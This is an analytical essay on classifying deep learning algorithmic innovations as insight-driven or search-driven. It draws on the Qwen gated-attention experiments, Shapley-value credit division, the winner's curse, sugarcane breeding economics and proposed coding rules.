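# Classifying deep learning innovations as insight-driven or search-driven

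## What does it mean to call a deep learning innovation insight-driven or search-driven?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on data. Its results have improved partly because developers use more computation for training and partly because of algorithmic innovations. An algorithmic innovation is a change to a network's architecture, training method or scaling recipe (the rule for how large a model to build and how much data to train it on) that gives better results from the same computation. An innovation is insight-driven if its gain is due mainly to prior understanding of why the change should work, and search-driven if its gain is due mainly to trying many alternatives and keeping the best. Most innovations involve some of both, which makes the labels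 hard to apply.

### A research loop that fits both labels

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full record of one such history. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen group and several universities, asked whether a gate would improve attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different places in a text. A gate is a set of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes from its input and multiplies into a signal to control how much of it passes through. Gates were an old idea, used in LSTMs (a network design from 1997), Highway Networks (2015) and many designs since. The team also had a clue from its own experiments with an existing design that used gates to choose among several components. The design still gave a substantial gain when there was only one component to choose.

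None of this settled where in the attention layer a gate should go, so the team tried five positions. It also varied whether a gate used one number for a whole attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the layer) or one for each dimension of the head's output, whether heads had separate gates or shared them, and whether the gate was applied by multiplying or adding. In all, it compared about 30 variants on models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the five positions in the larger model after training on 400 billion tokens (word fragments). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

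| Position of the gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 |
| On the attention output | 5.761 |
| On the values | 5.820 |
| On the queries | 5.981 |
| On the keys | 6.016 |
| After the final output layer | 6.017 |

Three other ways of enlarging the model lowered perplexity only to between 5.953 and 5.979, even though two of them added at least as many parameters as the gate, so size alone does not explain the result. The team kept the gate on the attention output, worked out reasons for its success, and published the work. Alibaba put the gate into its Qwen3-Next models. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper a best paper award, and the selection committee said that work on this scale is possible only with industrial computing resources.

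The change described in the paper can be described as either insight-driven or search-driven. Decades of experience with gates suggested it, and the paper offers two reasons why it works, supported by follow-up experiments. But that experience suggested all five positions about equally, three of them did little, and only the training runs showed which was best.

### Candidates, selection and the size of a gain

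A candidate is a proposed change that has not yet been accepted or rejected, and selection is the use of experiments to decide which candidates to keep. The table lists five candidate positions for the gate, of which one was kept. The gate in that position qualifies as an algorithmic innovation because it cut perplexity by about 4% while adding less than 2% to the running time.

The category of deep learning innovations is broad. The algorithmic changes covered in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) range from replacing the whole architecture to using a new learning-rate schedule, the plan for taking smaller steps as training goes on. A modern model contains many such changes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 across the initial training of two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

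An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a model to find out what it contributes. Qiu and colleagues suspected that their gate helped partly because most of its values were near 0, so it blocked much of the signal. When they replaced it with a version whose values could not fall below 0.5, perplexity rose from 5.761 to 5.900, which erased about half of the improvement. An ablation measures what a component does in the finished model, so we can't use it to tell how anyone came to propose that component.

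Drops in perplexity are a poor way to compare innovations, because a drop of 0.2 may be easy to get on one dataset and very hard on another. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe the calculation in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A model is trained with the innovation using computation C, and C′ is the estimated computation needed to reach the same performance without it. The gain is C′/C. For example, an innovation that halves the computation needed has a gain of 2 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024).

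An innovation's efficiency gain can vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), such that the new method with computation C/f(C) matches the old method with computation C. When they compared LSTMs with transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. A figure for an innovation's gain is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it applies.

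### Four things called insight

Someone who credits an innovation to insight may mean any of four quite different kinds of knowledge, and the gating study has examples of three.

A mathematical derivation is the most demanding of them. Inside an attention head, the model multiplies each token's representation X by a value matrix W_V, averages the results over positions with attention weights S, and multiplies by an output matrix W_O. For position i the result is the sum over j of S_ij X_j W_V W_O. There is no nonlinear step between W_V and W_O, so they act as a single matrix. In these models W_V maps each representation to 128 numbers, so the merged matrix has rank 128 at most and can express less than a full-rank one. A nonlinear step between the two matrices lifts the restriction. This fits the table, because gates on the values and on the attention output sit between W_V and W_O, while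 a gate after the output layer comes too late and gates on queries and keys alter only the weights S. Anyone could have done this algebra before training any model, and it would have narrowed the five gate positions to two, but the paper presents it after the results. It also explains only part of the improvement, since a nonlinear function on the attention output, without a gate, recovered only about a fifth of it.

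Findings about the internals of trained networks come from examining existing models. For example, earlier researchers had noticed that language models put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text regardless of what it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. In Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average, compared with 4.8% in the gated model. Such findings can come before or after an innovation. Here they did both, in a way, since the team cites a 2023 study that had already used gates to reduce extreme attention in other kinds of model, though its aim was to compress them.

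An analogy or hunch requires much less understanding. For example, gates had helped in LSTMs, so a researcher might guess that they would also help in attention. That is a reason to try them, and quite possibly a good one, but it doesn't explain how they would help and couldn't have been used to rank the five positions. It is doubtful that such a guess counts as "prior understanding of why the change should work", but it is probably what many people mean when they say that a researcher had an insight.

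Then there are regularities measured in earlier experiments. The standard example is scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size and its training data. Gundlach and colleagues describe the field's move from a 2020 law by Kaplan and co-workers, which favoured putting extra computation mostly into larger models, to the 2022 "Chinchilla" law of Hoffmann and co-workers, which holds that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so under the later law a hundredfold increase in computation should go to a model ten times larger, trained on ten times more data. Developers can apply this law confidently without knowing why it holds. It was also derived from a large number of training runs, so classifying its use as insight means counting the product of earlier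 trials as insight. Scaling laws can also be wrong. Later researchers traced the errors in the 2020 law to the use of small models, the omission of some parameters from the count and an unsuitable training schedule.

### Three things called search

The term "search" is equally loose. In an automated search, a program generates candidates, tests them and uses the scores to generate more. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung et al., 2021) tests the Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary program whose starting population contained the original transformer. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils et al., 2019) lists similar programs for finding activation functions, optimizers (the rules that update a network's parameters) and ways of altering training data. People still choose what the program may vary and what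 it starts from.

The Qwen team ran a human grid of variants, in which people write down the options, train a model for each and compare the results. Gencoglu and colleagues describe a less orderly version called "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method of training networks. Students start from a good existing model and modify it by trial and error, without a sound hypothesis, until the result is publishable, and then they come up with an explanation. Gencoglu and colleagues object to presenting a post hoc explanation, one produced after finding that a change works, as if it had come first. Their discussion paper, written by insiders, does not count how often this happens. A post hoc explanation may still be correct. Qiu and colleagues openly present theirs as an analysis of results they already had, and they ran new experiments to test it.

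Nobody runs the field-wide filter, the process by which most published ideas drop out of use. Narang and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published modifications to the transformer in one codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters, and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. To guard against faulty rebuilding, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters. Two beat the baseline after correction for the number of tests, but one of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

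One of the 19 combined the gate from the Qwen study with a second modification, and its advantage fell within the noise. This is weak evidence against the gate, because Zhao and colleagues trained that version only once, without tuning anything for it, and used 23 billion tokens where the Qwen team used at least 400 billion. They also found that all seven promising modifications that finished training at the larger size stayed ahead of the baseline there, so an advantage within the noise can still be a small real gain.

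The filter matters for the labels because each idea it selects from may have been carefully thought out. If all 19 modifications had been worthless, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold would still have produced at least one apparent winner about 62% of the time, and that winner would have come with a paper explaining why it works. A reader who looks only at the surviving ideas sees their good explanations but not the equally good ones for the ideas that failed.

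### What the bitter lesson covers

Discussions of this subject often cite Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), often as if it had settled the matter in favour of search. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation work best in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In Sutton's account, building researchers' knowledge of a domain into a system helps at first, but then progress stalls and an approach that scales up computation eventually overtakes it. Sutton's examples are chess (where massive search beat the world champion in 1997), Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In vision, hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes gave way to networks with little built in beyond convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and a few invariances.

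So the essay contrasts general methods with built-in human knowledge of chess, speech or sight. Sutton does not discuss how people discover the general methods. In the essay, "search" means something an AI system does, such as looking ahead through possible moves, while in "search-driven" it means researchers trying out designs. Sutton comes closest to the topic near the end, where he advises building in only methods that can themselves find and capture the world's complexity. Readers could extend that advice to network design, but Sutton does not.

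A method can satisfy the bitter lesson and still come from understanding. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of positional encodings, which represent the order of a transformer's tokens. Researchers studied why the early encodings worked poorly on long texts and devised others that scale better. The new encodings contain no human knowledge about any domain, but Potts attributes them to careful study of the transformer and its learned representations. The Qwen gate is equally general, and would be whether researchers had chosen its position by algebra or at random.

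### Why the classification is wanted

Most of the interest in these labels comes from an argument about interpretability, which is research into what trained networks compute internally. Some people use the word only for reverse engineering mechanisms, while others, including Potts, also use it for any analysis of how models behave and learn. Safety researchers do much of this work in the hope of detecting dangerous behaviour, but understanding networks better might also help people build more capable ones. The forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* weighs that risk and supplies the argument's premise, which is that historically most advances in capability came from a mix of high-level insights and trial and error, not from detailed understanding of neural networks. (High-level insights count in the premise's favour, as trial and error does, so a hunch about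 gates would support it.) The argument is that if capability progress has made little use of detailed understanding, then producing more of it through interpretability is unlikely to speed progress up, and researchers can pursue and publish such work with less worry. The premise depends on the insight share, the fraction of a stated total of algorithmic progress that one credits to insight, so a high share would weaken the argument.

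## How can one gain be divided between the idea and the experiments that selected it?

An insight share adds up credit from many innovations, so calculating it requires first deciding how much of each gain, such as the gate's, belongs to insight. A simple statistical model of this problem treats a candidate's gain as a random draw from a distribution, and research as drawing N candidates, testing them all and keeping the best. Insight changes the distribution, and search raises N.

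### A worked example

Suppose the gains from candidates proposed without understanding follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so half of these candidates make the model worse. Gains from candidates proposed with understanding have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. They vary more because researchers who understand a system can try bolder changes. The team can test 20 candidates.

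If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the expected gain of the best of N candidates is μ + σm, where m is the expected largest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 draws, m is about 1.87. This gives four expected gains:

| | One candidate | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Without insight | 0 | 1.87 |
| With insight | 1 | 4.73 |

A team with both insight and search expects to gain 4.73. Insight alone would add 1 and search alone would add 1.87. A further 1.87 appears only when the two are combined, because a wider spread of candidates helps only if someone can pick the best of them. Insight's share depends on the order in which we credit the two factors, since this extra amount is assigned to whichever comes last. If we credit insight first, it gets the step from 0 to 1, which is 21% of the total. If we credit search first, insight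 gets the step from 1.87 to 4.73, which is 61%.

Both figures are reasonable measures of the idea's value. The 21% is how much the idea would help a team that could do only one training run, and the 61% is how much a team that tests 20 candidates anyway would lose without it. Large AI companies run many experiments however much they understand, so the 61% is closer to their situation.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, is a standard compromise. It averages what each member adds over all the orders in which the members could join. Insight adds 1 in one order and 2.87 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1.93, or 41% of the total, and search gets the other 59%. This splits the joint 1.87 equally between them.

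The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a gain that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, factors that add the same amount in every combination get equal credit, a factor that never adds anything gets none, and when two problems are added together, each factor's shares are added too. These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but nothing in an innovation's history makes an equal split more correct than any other for the part of the gain that required both the idea and the experiments.

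### When the order matters

If insight raises only the mean gain of the candidates, its share is the same whether we credit it before or after search. Suppose it raises the mean from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation stays at 1. The best of 20 informed candidates then gains 2.87 on average, and insight accounts for 1 of that in either order, or 35%. If insight instead raises only the standard deviation, from 1 to 2, and the mean stays at 0, a single informed candidate gains nothing on average. Insight then gets 0% if credited first, 50% if credited last and 25% by the Shapley value. Two people who disagree about credit may therefore be disagreeing about whether insight improves the typical candidate or only the occasional excellent one.

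The split changes slowly with the number of trials, because the best result improves slowly as more candidates are tested. In the original example, testing 100 candidates instead of 20 lowers insight's Shapley share from 41% to 37%, and the share cannot fall below 25% however many are tested.

Insight and search can also substitute for each other, and the gate study is a real example. This calculation takes as given the hunch that a gate might help and covers only the choice of position. The five positions lowered perplexity by 0.265, 0.206, 0.045, 0.010 and 0.009, so a position picked at random would have given 0.107 on average. If the team had done its algebra on the two matrices beforehand, it could have picked at random between the two best positions, for an average of 0.2355. Testing all five gave 0.265, and the algebra could not have improved on that. The algebra would therefore get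 81% of the improvement over a random pick if credited first and nothing if credited last. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 41%, which matches the worked example only by coincidence. The algebra could also have saved three of the five training runs, a benefit that perplexity doesn't measure.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- A real team can reject a candidate that is worse than its existing method. If we allow for this, a single uninformed candidate is worth 0.40 instead of 0, and insight's Shapley share rises from 41% to 45%. The order then matters a little even when insight moves only the mean, with shares of 28% and 41%.
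- Insight is free in the model, but in practice it takes people and computation that could have gone into more trials.
- The draws are independent and happen in one round, whereas real teams learn from early trials what to try next. Part of what search produces is insight.
- There is only one innovation, and real innovations interact with each other.

Insight's share also depends on the units in which the gain is measured. Suppose that one unit of gain stands for a doubling of efficiency, and that insight moves only the mean. Insight alone then typically multiplies efficiency by 2, search alone by about 3.6 and both by about 7.3. Insight's share of the increase in these raw factors is 16% if it is counted first and 58% if it is counted second. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the share is again 35% in either order. Compute-equivalent gains are also multiplicative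 factors, so it is best to take their logarithms before dividing them between insight and search.

### Shapley values for computer vision

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), researchers at Epoch AI, used the Shapley value on a related question. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, they asked how much of the improvement in image classification came from better algorithms, more computation and more data. They fitted a formula to results from over a hundred models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The formula treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for computation and one for data. Each curve can also shift with the calendar year, and that shift represents algorithmic progress.

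Because the curves are multiplied together, extra computation helps a model more when it has plenty of data. The credit each factor gets therefore depends on the order in which one replaces the old year, computation and data with the new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged the credit over all six possible orders.

In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall split at roughly 45% for algorithms, 45% for computation and 10% for data. The share credited to algorithms varied widely with the models compared. It was 70.6% between AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, and the later ResNeXt-101, but only 24.9% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a later model that used more computation and data. The shares changed little when they repeated the division with accuracy on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For example, the algorithmic share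 between AlexNet and BiT-L fell from 40.8% to 39.9%.

These figures do not separate insight from search. The formula includes only the computation used to train each finished model, not the experiments its designers ran beforehand, so whatever those experiments contributed is part of the algorithmic 45%. Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded models found by automated architecture search, because such models probably scale differently.

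Dividing the algorithmic part further, between insight and search, would be harder. A Shapley value needs all four entries in the table above, and for most innovations we know only one, the gain with both. Erdil and Besiroglu could fit a formula because their models differed in year, computation and data, and they used it to estimate the combinations that nobody had built. There is no comparable set of innovations for which we know both how much the inventors understood and how many candidates they tried.

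### The winner's curse

So far the team has known exactly how good each candidate is, but real training runs are noisy. The same design gives slightly different results from different random starting points, so a candidate can come out on top partly by luck. Picking the highest score favours candidates whose errors were positive, so the winner's measured gain is too high on average. This selection bias is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

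In the extreme case, none of the 20 candidates has any real effect. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the best of them will still appear to gain 1.87 on average.

In the worked example, the effect depends on how the noise compares with the real differences between candidates. If the true gains have standard deviation σ and the errors have standard deviation τ, the real part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is σ²/(σ² + τ²). With τ = 1, that is half for the uninformed candidates and four fifths for the informed ones, whose true gains are more spread out. The expected results are:

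| | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| One uninformed candidate | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 20 uninformed candidates | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| One informed candidate | 1 | 1 |
| Best of 20 informed candidates | 4.34 | 5.18 |
| Insight's Shapley share | 46% | 34% |

Noise makes search less useful because the team sometimes picks the wrong candidate, so insight's true share rises from 41% to 46%. But the measured gains exaggerate how useful search was, and calculating from them would put insight's share at 34%. A record of winning scores will therefore tend to overstate both what search achieved and the size of the innovation.

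The remedy is to train the winner again from a fresh start and report only the new result, which was not used to select it. Testing the winner at another size, as Zhao and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose.

### Sugarcane and the economics of search

Economists have modelled research this way for half a century. Evenson and Kislev took the idea for *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) from the history of sugarcane breeding. At first, growers propagated cane from cuttings, which are genetically identical, so they had very little to choose from. Then researchers discovered how to make cane flower and reproduce sexually, and random crosses produced seedlings with far more variance. Later, breeders crossed plants deliberately for the traits they wanted, which raised the mean.

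In Evenson and Kislev's model, which is similar to the one above with some additions, applied researchers test n candidates from a distribution each period and adopt the best one only if it beats the current technology. Their illustration uses an exponential distribution, which starts at a minimum θ and has a long tail of high values. Its density is λe^(−λ(x−θ)), and the expected best of n draws is θ + (1/λ)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). The first trial raises the expected best by 1/λ above θ, and the twentieth raises it by only a twentieth as much. Basic science can raise θ, widen the distribution or open up a new one. Their example of widening is a rice institute in the Philippines that collected 15,000 varieties for breeders to draw on.

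Without new science, search in this model eventually stops. As the current technology improves, a further trial becomes less likely to beat it, until even one trial would cost more than its expected benefit. If science keeps raising θ at a constant rate and the number of trials per period stays the same, technology eventually improves at the same rate as science. More testing then narrows the gap between what is known and what is in use, but it doesn't change the long-run rate of progress.

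This makes credit hard to divide, because every improvement in the model comes from a trial, yet doubling the number of trials doesn't change the long-run rate of improvement. Doubling the pace of science doubles that rate. This result holds only if science advances independently of the trials, and that condition fits deep learning poorly. Scaling laws, for example, came from large numbers of training runs.

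The sugarcane records are unusually useful because a breeding station in Barbados ran an old and a new programme side by side. The old programme, which used random crosses, released 10 important varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928. From 1929 to 1939, it needed about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety. The new programme, which used deliberate crosses, needed about 1,800 seedlings for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. Its returns had begun to diminish too, but it still needed far fewer seedlings per success than the old programme.

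Evenson and Kislev (2005) later applied the model to the high-yielding crops of the Green Revolution. They cite the economist Zvi Griliches, who called the technique behind hybrid corn the "invention of a method of invention". Breeders still had to use the technique to find varieties that suited each location. Insight that improves the source of candidates can therefore earn credit for many later innovations that individually show little insight.

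### Science as a map

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat invention as a search through combinations of components and propose that scientific knowledge helps inventors in three ways. It leads them more directly to useful combinations, rules out fruitless ones and gives them a reason to continue after failures. It should help most when the components are highly coupled, meaning that a small change to one strongly affects how the others work.

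They had already described the idea for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, which contrasts "mapped searching" with "shotgun sampling". Their example of shotgun sampling is Thomas Edison, who tried some 1,000 combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape while developing the light bulb. He had a cheap and clear test, which was how long each bulb stayed lit. Drug companies that screened huge numbers of compounds did less well, partly because their simple cell tests were poor guides to what a drug would do in a person. As with noisy training runs, a large N helps much less when the test is bad.

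The same article describes cases of mapped searching that match the three proposed benefits. Hewlett-Packard's engineers used the physics of superheated liquids to get the inkjet printer working, after several other organisations had spent millions on the technology. At Lord Corporation, which makes adhesives and dampers, a calculation showed that the fluids under development would be impractical even at their best, so the company switched to another kind. At Eli Lilly, David Wong had a theory of how brain cells absorb serotonin, so he kept studying a group of compounds that had failed before and eventually found Prozac.

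Prozac is hard to fit into the propose-and-select model because the theory helped partly by keeping researchers searching. If insight is the reason they ran 20 trials instead of 5, it arguably deserves some of the credit for the extra trials.

Fleming and Sorenson tested their idea on US patents granted in May and June 1990, a study that Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019) describe in *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions*. Of the 16,822 patents, 2,919 cited scientific publications. Fleming and Sorenson compared the number of scientific references in each patent with the number of citations it later received, a common measure of an invention's importance. They found an elasticity of about 10%, meaning that 1% more scientific references went with about 0.1% more citations. They also report that the benefit varied with the type of technology, as they had predicted.

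Poege and colleagues studied the link on a much larger scale, with 4.8 million patent families (groups of patents on the same invention). Over five years, patents that cited the most influential tenth of science received 10.1 citations on average, compared with 4.9 for patents that cited the least influential tenth and 5.1 for patents that cited no science. So the quality of the science seems to matter, not just whether a patent draws on it. Smaller studies disagree in places. Poege and colleagues mention a study of 116 biotechnology firms, which found that influential publications were no more likely than others to lead to influential patents.

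These results are correlations, so they only weakly support the view that science improves the candidates. Inventors who read good science may also have more money and talent. The studies cover only granted patents, which have already passed a selection process. They don't record how many attempts each inventor made, so they can't be used to separate the effect of better candidates from the effect of more trials.

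### Whether a correct division exists

Some people would say that a gain can't be divided this way, because when two causes are both necessary, it makes no sense to ask how much of the result each produced. It would be like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length and how much to its width.

The model supports this in some cases. Suppose that blind trials would never have found an innovation, and that nobody would have adopted it without tests. Then neither insight nor search alone produces any gain. Insight gets 0% of the credit if credited first, 100% if credited last, and 50% by the Shapley value, which averages the two. Every innovation of this kind would get the same 50%, so the figure reflects the averaging rule and carries no information about the research.

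The objection applies to some gains more than others. When insight moves only the mean, the contributions add, and the division is the same in either order. In the original example, 1 unit of the 4.73 clearly belongs to insight and 1.87 to search, which leaves 1.87 in dispute. It would be more honest to report insight's share in that example as 21% to 61% than as 41%.

Another reply is to ask instead how much later the innovation would have arrived without the understanding. This question has an answer even when both causes were necessary. In the model, with normal distributions, a team would have to test about half a million uninformed candidates to match the best of 20 informed ones. At 20 trials a month, that would take over 2,000 years.

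This answer is very sensitive to how often blind trials produce large gains. If we keep the same means and standard deviations but use exponential distributions, in which very good candidates are less rare, about 750 trials are enough, or about three years' work. The Shapley share falls only from 41% to 37%. The question about delay is more meaningful than the question about shares, but it is much harder to answer because it depends on the rarest candidates.

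Sometimes the data allow a direct estimate. The new sugarcane programme in Barbados needed about 33,000 seedlings to produce 14 successful varieties. At the old programme's success rate, it would have needed about 182,000, and testing them at the same pace would have taken about 55 years instead of ten. This assumes that the varieties were equally valuable and that the old programme's success rate would not have fallen further.

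Such a calculation also assumes that nobody else would have had the missing insight. Canon invented the inkjet printer independently of Hewlett-Packard, so without Hewlett-Packard's understanding of superheated liquids, inkjet printers might have arrived only a little later. Removing one team's insight can therefore cause a short delay even when removing it from every team would cause a long one.

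## What rules could sort innovations into the two classes?

The sugarcane breeders counted their seedlings, so we can estimate how much deliberate crossing helped them. Deep learning researchers have mostly left papers, code and memories. Classifying innovations from these requires a coding rule, a written test that different readers can apply to the same evidence. The table gives six candidate rules.

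| Rule | An innovation is insight-driven if | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | the candidate came from theory or analysis, not from a list of options, a program or an accident | notes, proposals and messages from before the first test |
| Prediction | someone stated a specific result in advance | a dated record of the prediction |
| Trial count | the team tried few alternatives | a log of every run, including abandoned ones |
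| Explanation | a correct explanation existed when developers adopted the change | the date of adoption and the explanations available by then |
| Survival | the inventors' own explanation later held up | follow-up experiments, preferably by other people |
| Delay | people without the understanding would have taken much longer to find it | the success rate of uninformed trials, or cases of independent discovery |

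Nobody appears to have published any of these six rules as a way of classifying human innovations in deep learning. The source rule resembles how drug researchers have sorted medicines by origin, and one group has classified the sources of ideas in architectures that an AI system designed. The prediction rule adapts a recent proposal about how to do machine learning research. The other four are new, though research on the psychology of creativity gives some support to counting trials.

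### Rules about how the innovation was found

The source rule is probably the most natural of the six, but a candidate can come from a theory and then work for some other reason. For example, the cholesterol drug ezetimibe came out of a project aimed at a particular protein, but researchers noticed that their lead molecule had an effect in animals that did not depend on that protein. Ezetimibe counts as insight-driven under the source rule because the theory led them to the molecule, even though the theory was not why it worked. When researchers publish an idea, they may also make its origin sound tidier than it was.

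The nearest published basis for the prediction rule is a position paper. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that machine learning should value ideas for the "signatures" they predict. A signature is a measurable pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and researchers then design an experiment to look for it. For example, a theory of extremely wide networks implies that an ordinary network should closely follow a linear approximation early in training, and that wider networks should follow it more closely. Researchers checked this on image classifiers. Diaz-Rodriguez advises against generic predictions such as "better generalization".

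A coding rule should count a prediction as evidence of insight only if it was specific and someone wrote it down before the runs. "Gates on the values and the attention output will beat the other three" is specific enough. "We expected the gate to help" is not, because few people test a change they expect to fail.

Even a specific prediction can be lucky. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes a person who habitually calls heads and is mostly right because the coin happens to be loaded towards heads. The person knows nothing about the coin. Coders could require a reason for the prediction and a second prediction about something other than performance. This would exclude most lucky guesses, but it would also exclude many researchers who understood what they were doing and didn't write it down.

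The trial-count rule needs a threshold, and any threshold will be arbitrary. The new sugarcane programme in Barbados needed well over a thousand seedlings for each success, so it would count as search-driven under any plausible threshold. Yet it needed far fewer than the old programme, because the breeders understood better which plants to cross. A count is informative only when compared with the number of trials that uninformed researchers would have needed.

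It also matters whose trials we count. A team's own log leaves out other teams' failures, so a team that succeeds with its only idea appears not to have searched, even if many others tried and failed. A high count can also just mean that a team was careful. Simonton points out that Thomas Edison's tests of hundreds of lamp filaments give us more confidence that he chose the best one available than a dozen tests would have.

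### Rules about explanations and delay

The gate from the Qwen study passes the explanation rule if we accept the team's post hoc account of why it works, which they had published by the time Alibaba adopted the gate. But that account played no part in the decision about where to put the gate. Moving the deadline from adoption back to the first successful test would fix this case, though it would make the evidence harder to find because a first test, unlike adoption, usually leaves no public trace.

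The survival rule has the same weakness with post hoc explanations, and it can also count an insight-driven practice as search-driven. A false theory can still lead people to the right action if it is correlated with the truth. For example, people once drained marshes to prevent malaria because they believed that bad air caused it. This did reduce malaria, because mosquitoes breed in marshes. Since the explanation failed, the rule would count the practice as search-driven, although nobody arrived at it by trying a long list of measures and keeping the best.

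Whether an explanation survives also depends on how much it has been tested. Researchers test the explanations of popular innovations more often than those of obscure ones, so they have more chances to refute them. A coder in 2030 may classify an innovation differently from a coder in 2026, even though what the inventors knew has not changed.

The delay rule turns the question at the end of the previous section into a test. *Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the US Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering of where the technology in new weapons came from, uses this reasoning for the transistor. It argues that people who merely wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids. This is plausible, but it is only a judgement, as most applications of the rule would be.

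The delay rule gives too little credit to understanding when trials take little compute. If the Qwen team had done its algebra first, anyone else could still have found the gate's best position with three more training runs, so the position would count as search-driven even though the team had reasoned its way there. Classifications would also change over time, because as computation gets cheaper, more past innovations would count as ones that uninformed trials would have found "soon".

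The prediction rule comes closest of the six to the definition of insight-driven, which requires prior understanding of why the change should work. A dated prediction with a stated reason is direct evidence of that understanding, but it is also the evidence researchers are least likely to have kept. A coder who relied on this rule alone would have to leave most innovations unclassified, so it makes sense to code each innovation under every rule for which there is evidence and to report each rule's results separately.

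### Simonton's measure of sightedness

The rules so far are yes-or-no tests, but the psychologist Simonton devised a graded measure to settle a dispute about creativity. In 1960 Donald Campbell proposed that all creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, that is, by producing ideas without knowing which are good and then keeping the ones that prove useful. Critics and supporters argued about this for decades, and Simonton blames the deadlock partly on the lack of a precise definition of "blind".

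The measure describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- p is the initial probability that the person will produce the idea.
- u is its utility, or how useful it turns out to be.
- v is how much the person already knew about that utility.

The sightedness of a single idea is s = p × u × v, and its blindness is 1 − s. For a set of k ideas, sightedness is the average of the individual values:

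S = (1/k) × (p₁u₁v₁ + p₂u₂v₂ + … + p_k u_k v_k)

Simonton's earlier metric, published in 2011, compared only p and v, and the 2013 paper rejects it as incorrect. Simonton's later paper *Scientific Creativity* uses the same three parameters to define personal creativity as c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), so the most creative ideas are useful, improbable and surprising.

The choice of gate position is a convenient example. Let p be the chance that the team would try a given position first, and let u be the position's improvement in perplexity divided by the largest improvement. The five positions then have utilities of 1, 0.78, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.03. The values of p and v have to be invented. If the team has only a hunch that gates might help, suppose that all five positions are equally likely to be tried first and that v is 0.1. If the team has done the algebra in advance, suppose that it considers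 only the two promising positions, that it is equally likely to start with either, and that v is 0.5 for both.

| | Hunch only | After the algebra |
|---|---|---|
| p of the best position | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| v of the best position | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sightedness of the best position, s | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Sightedness of all five positions, S | 0.008 | 0.089 |
| Creativity of the best position, c | 0.72 | 0.25 |

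Under the formulas, the winning choice becomes about 12 times more sighted, as it should, but also less creative, because a result that someone can work out in advance is less surprising. Simonton regards this inverse relation between sightedness and creativity as the main point. He accepts that it follows directly from the definitions, but argues that the definitions are reasonable and that the relation still has interesting consequences. For example, highly sighted ideas must all score low on creativity, while blind ones can score anywhere.

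The measure has serious problems as a way of coding innovations. The probabilities in a set can't add up to more than 1, so S can't exceed 1/k for a set of k positions. Even a team with perfect knowledge would score only 0.2 on a set of five positions. This means scores for sets of different sizes aren't comparable, and a coder can change S just by listing more options that nobody would have tried.

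Another difficulty is that v measures knowledge that an idea will work, not understanding of why. A researcher who had seen a competitor's unpublished results would have a v close to 1 without understanding why the idea works. Simonton also defines all three numbers from the point of view of the person having the idea. An outside coder would have to guess them, and guessing 0.3 instead of 0.1 for v would triple s.

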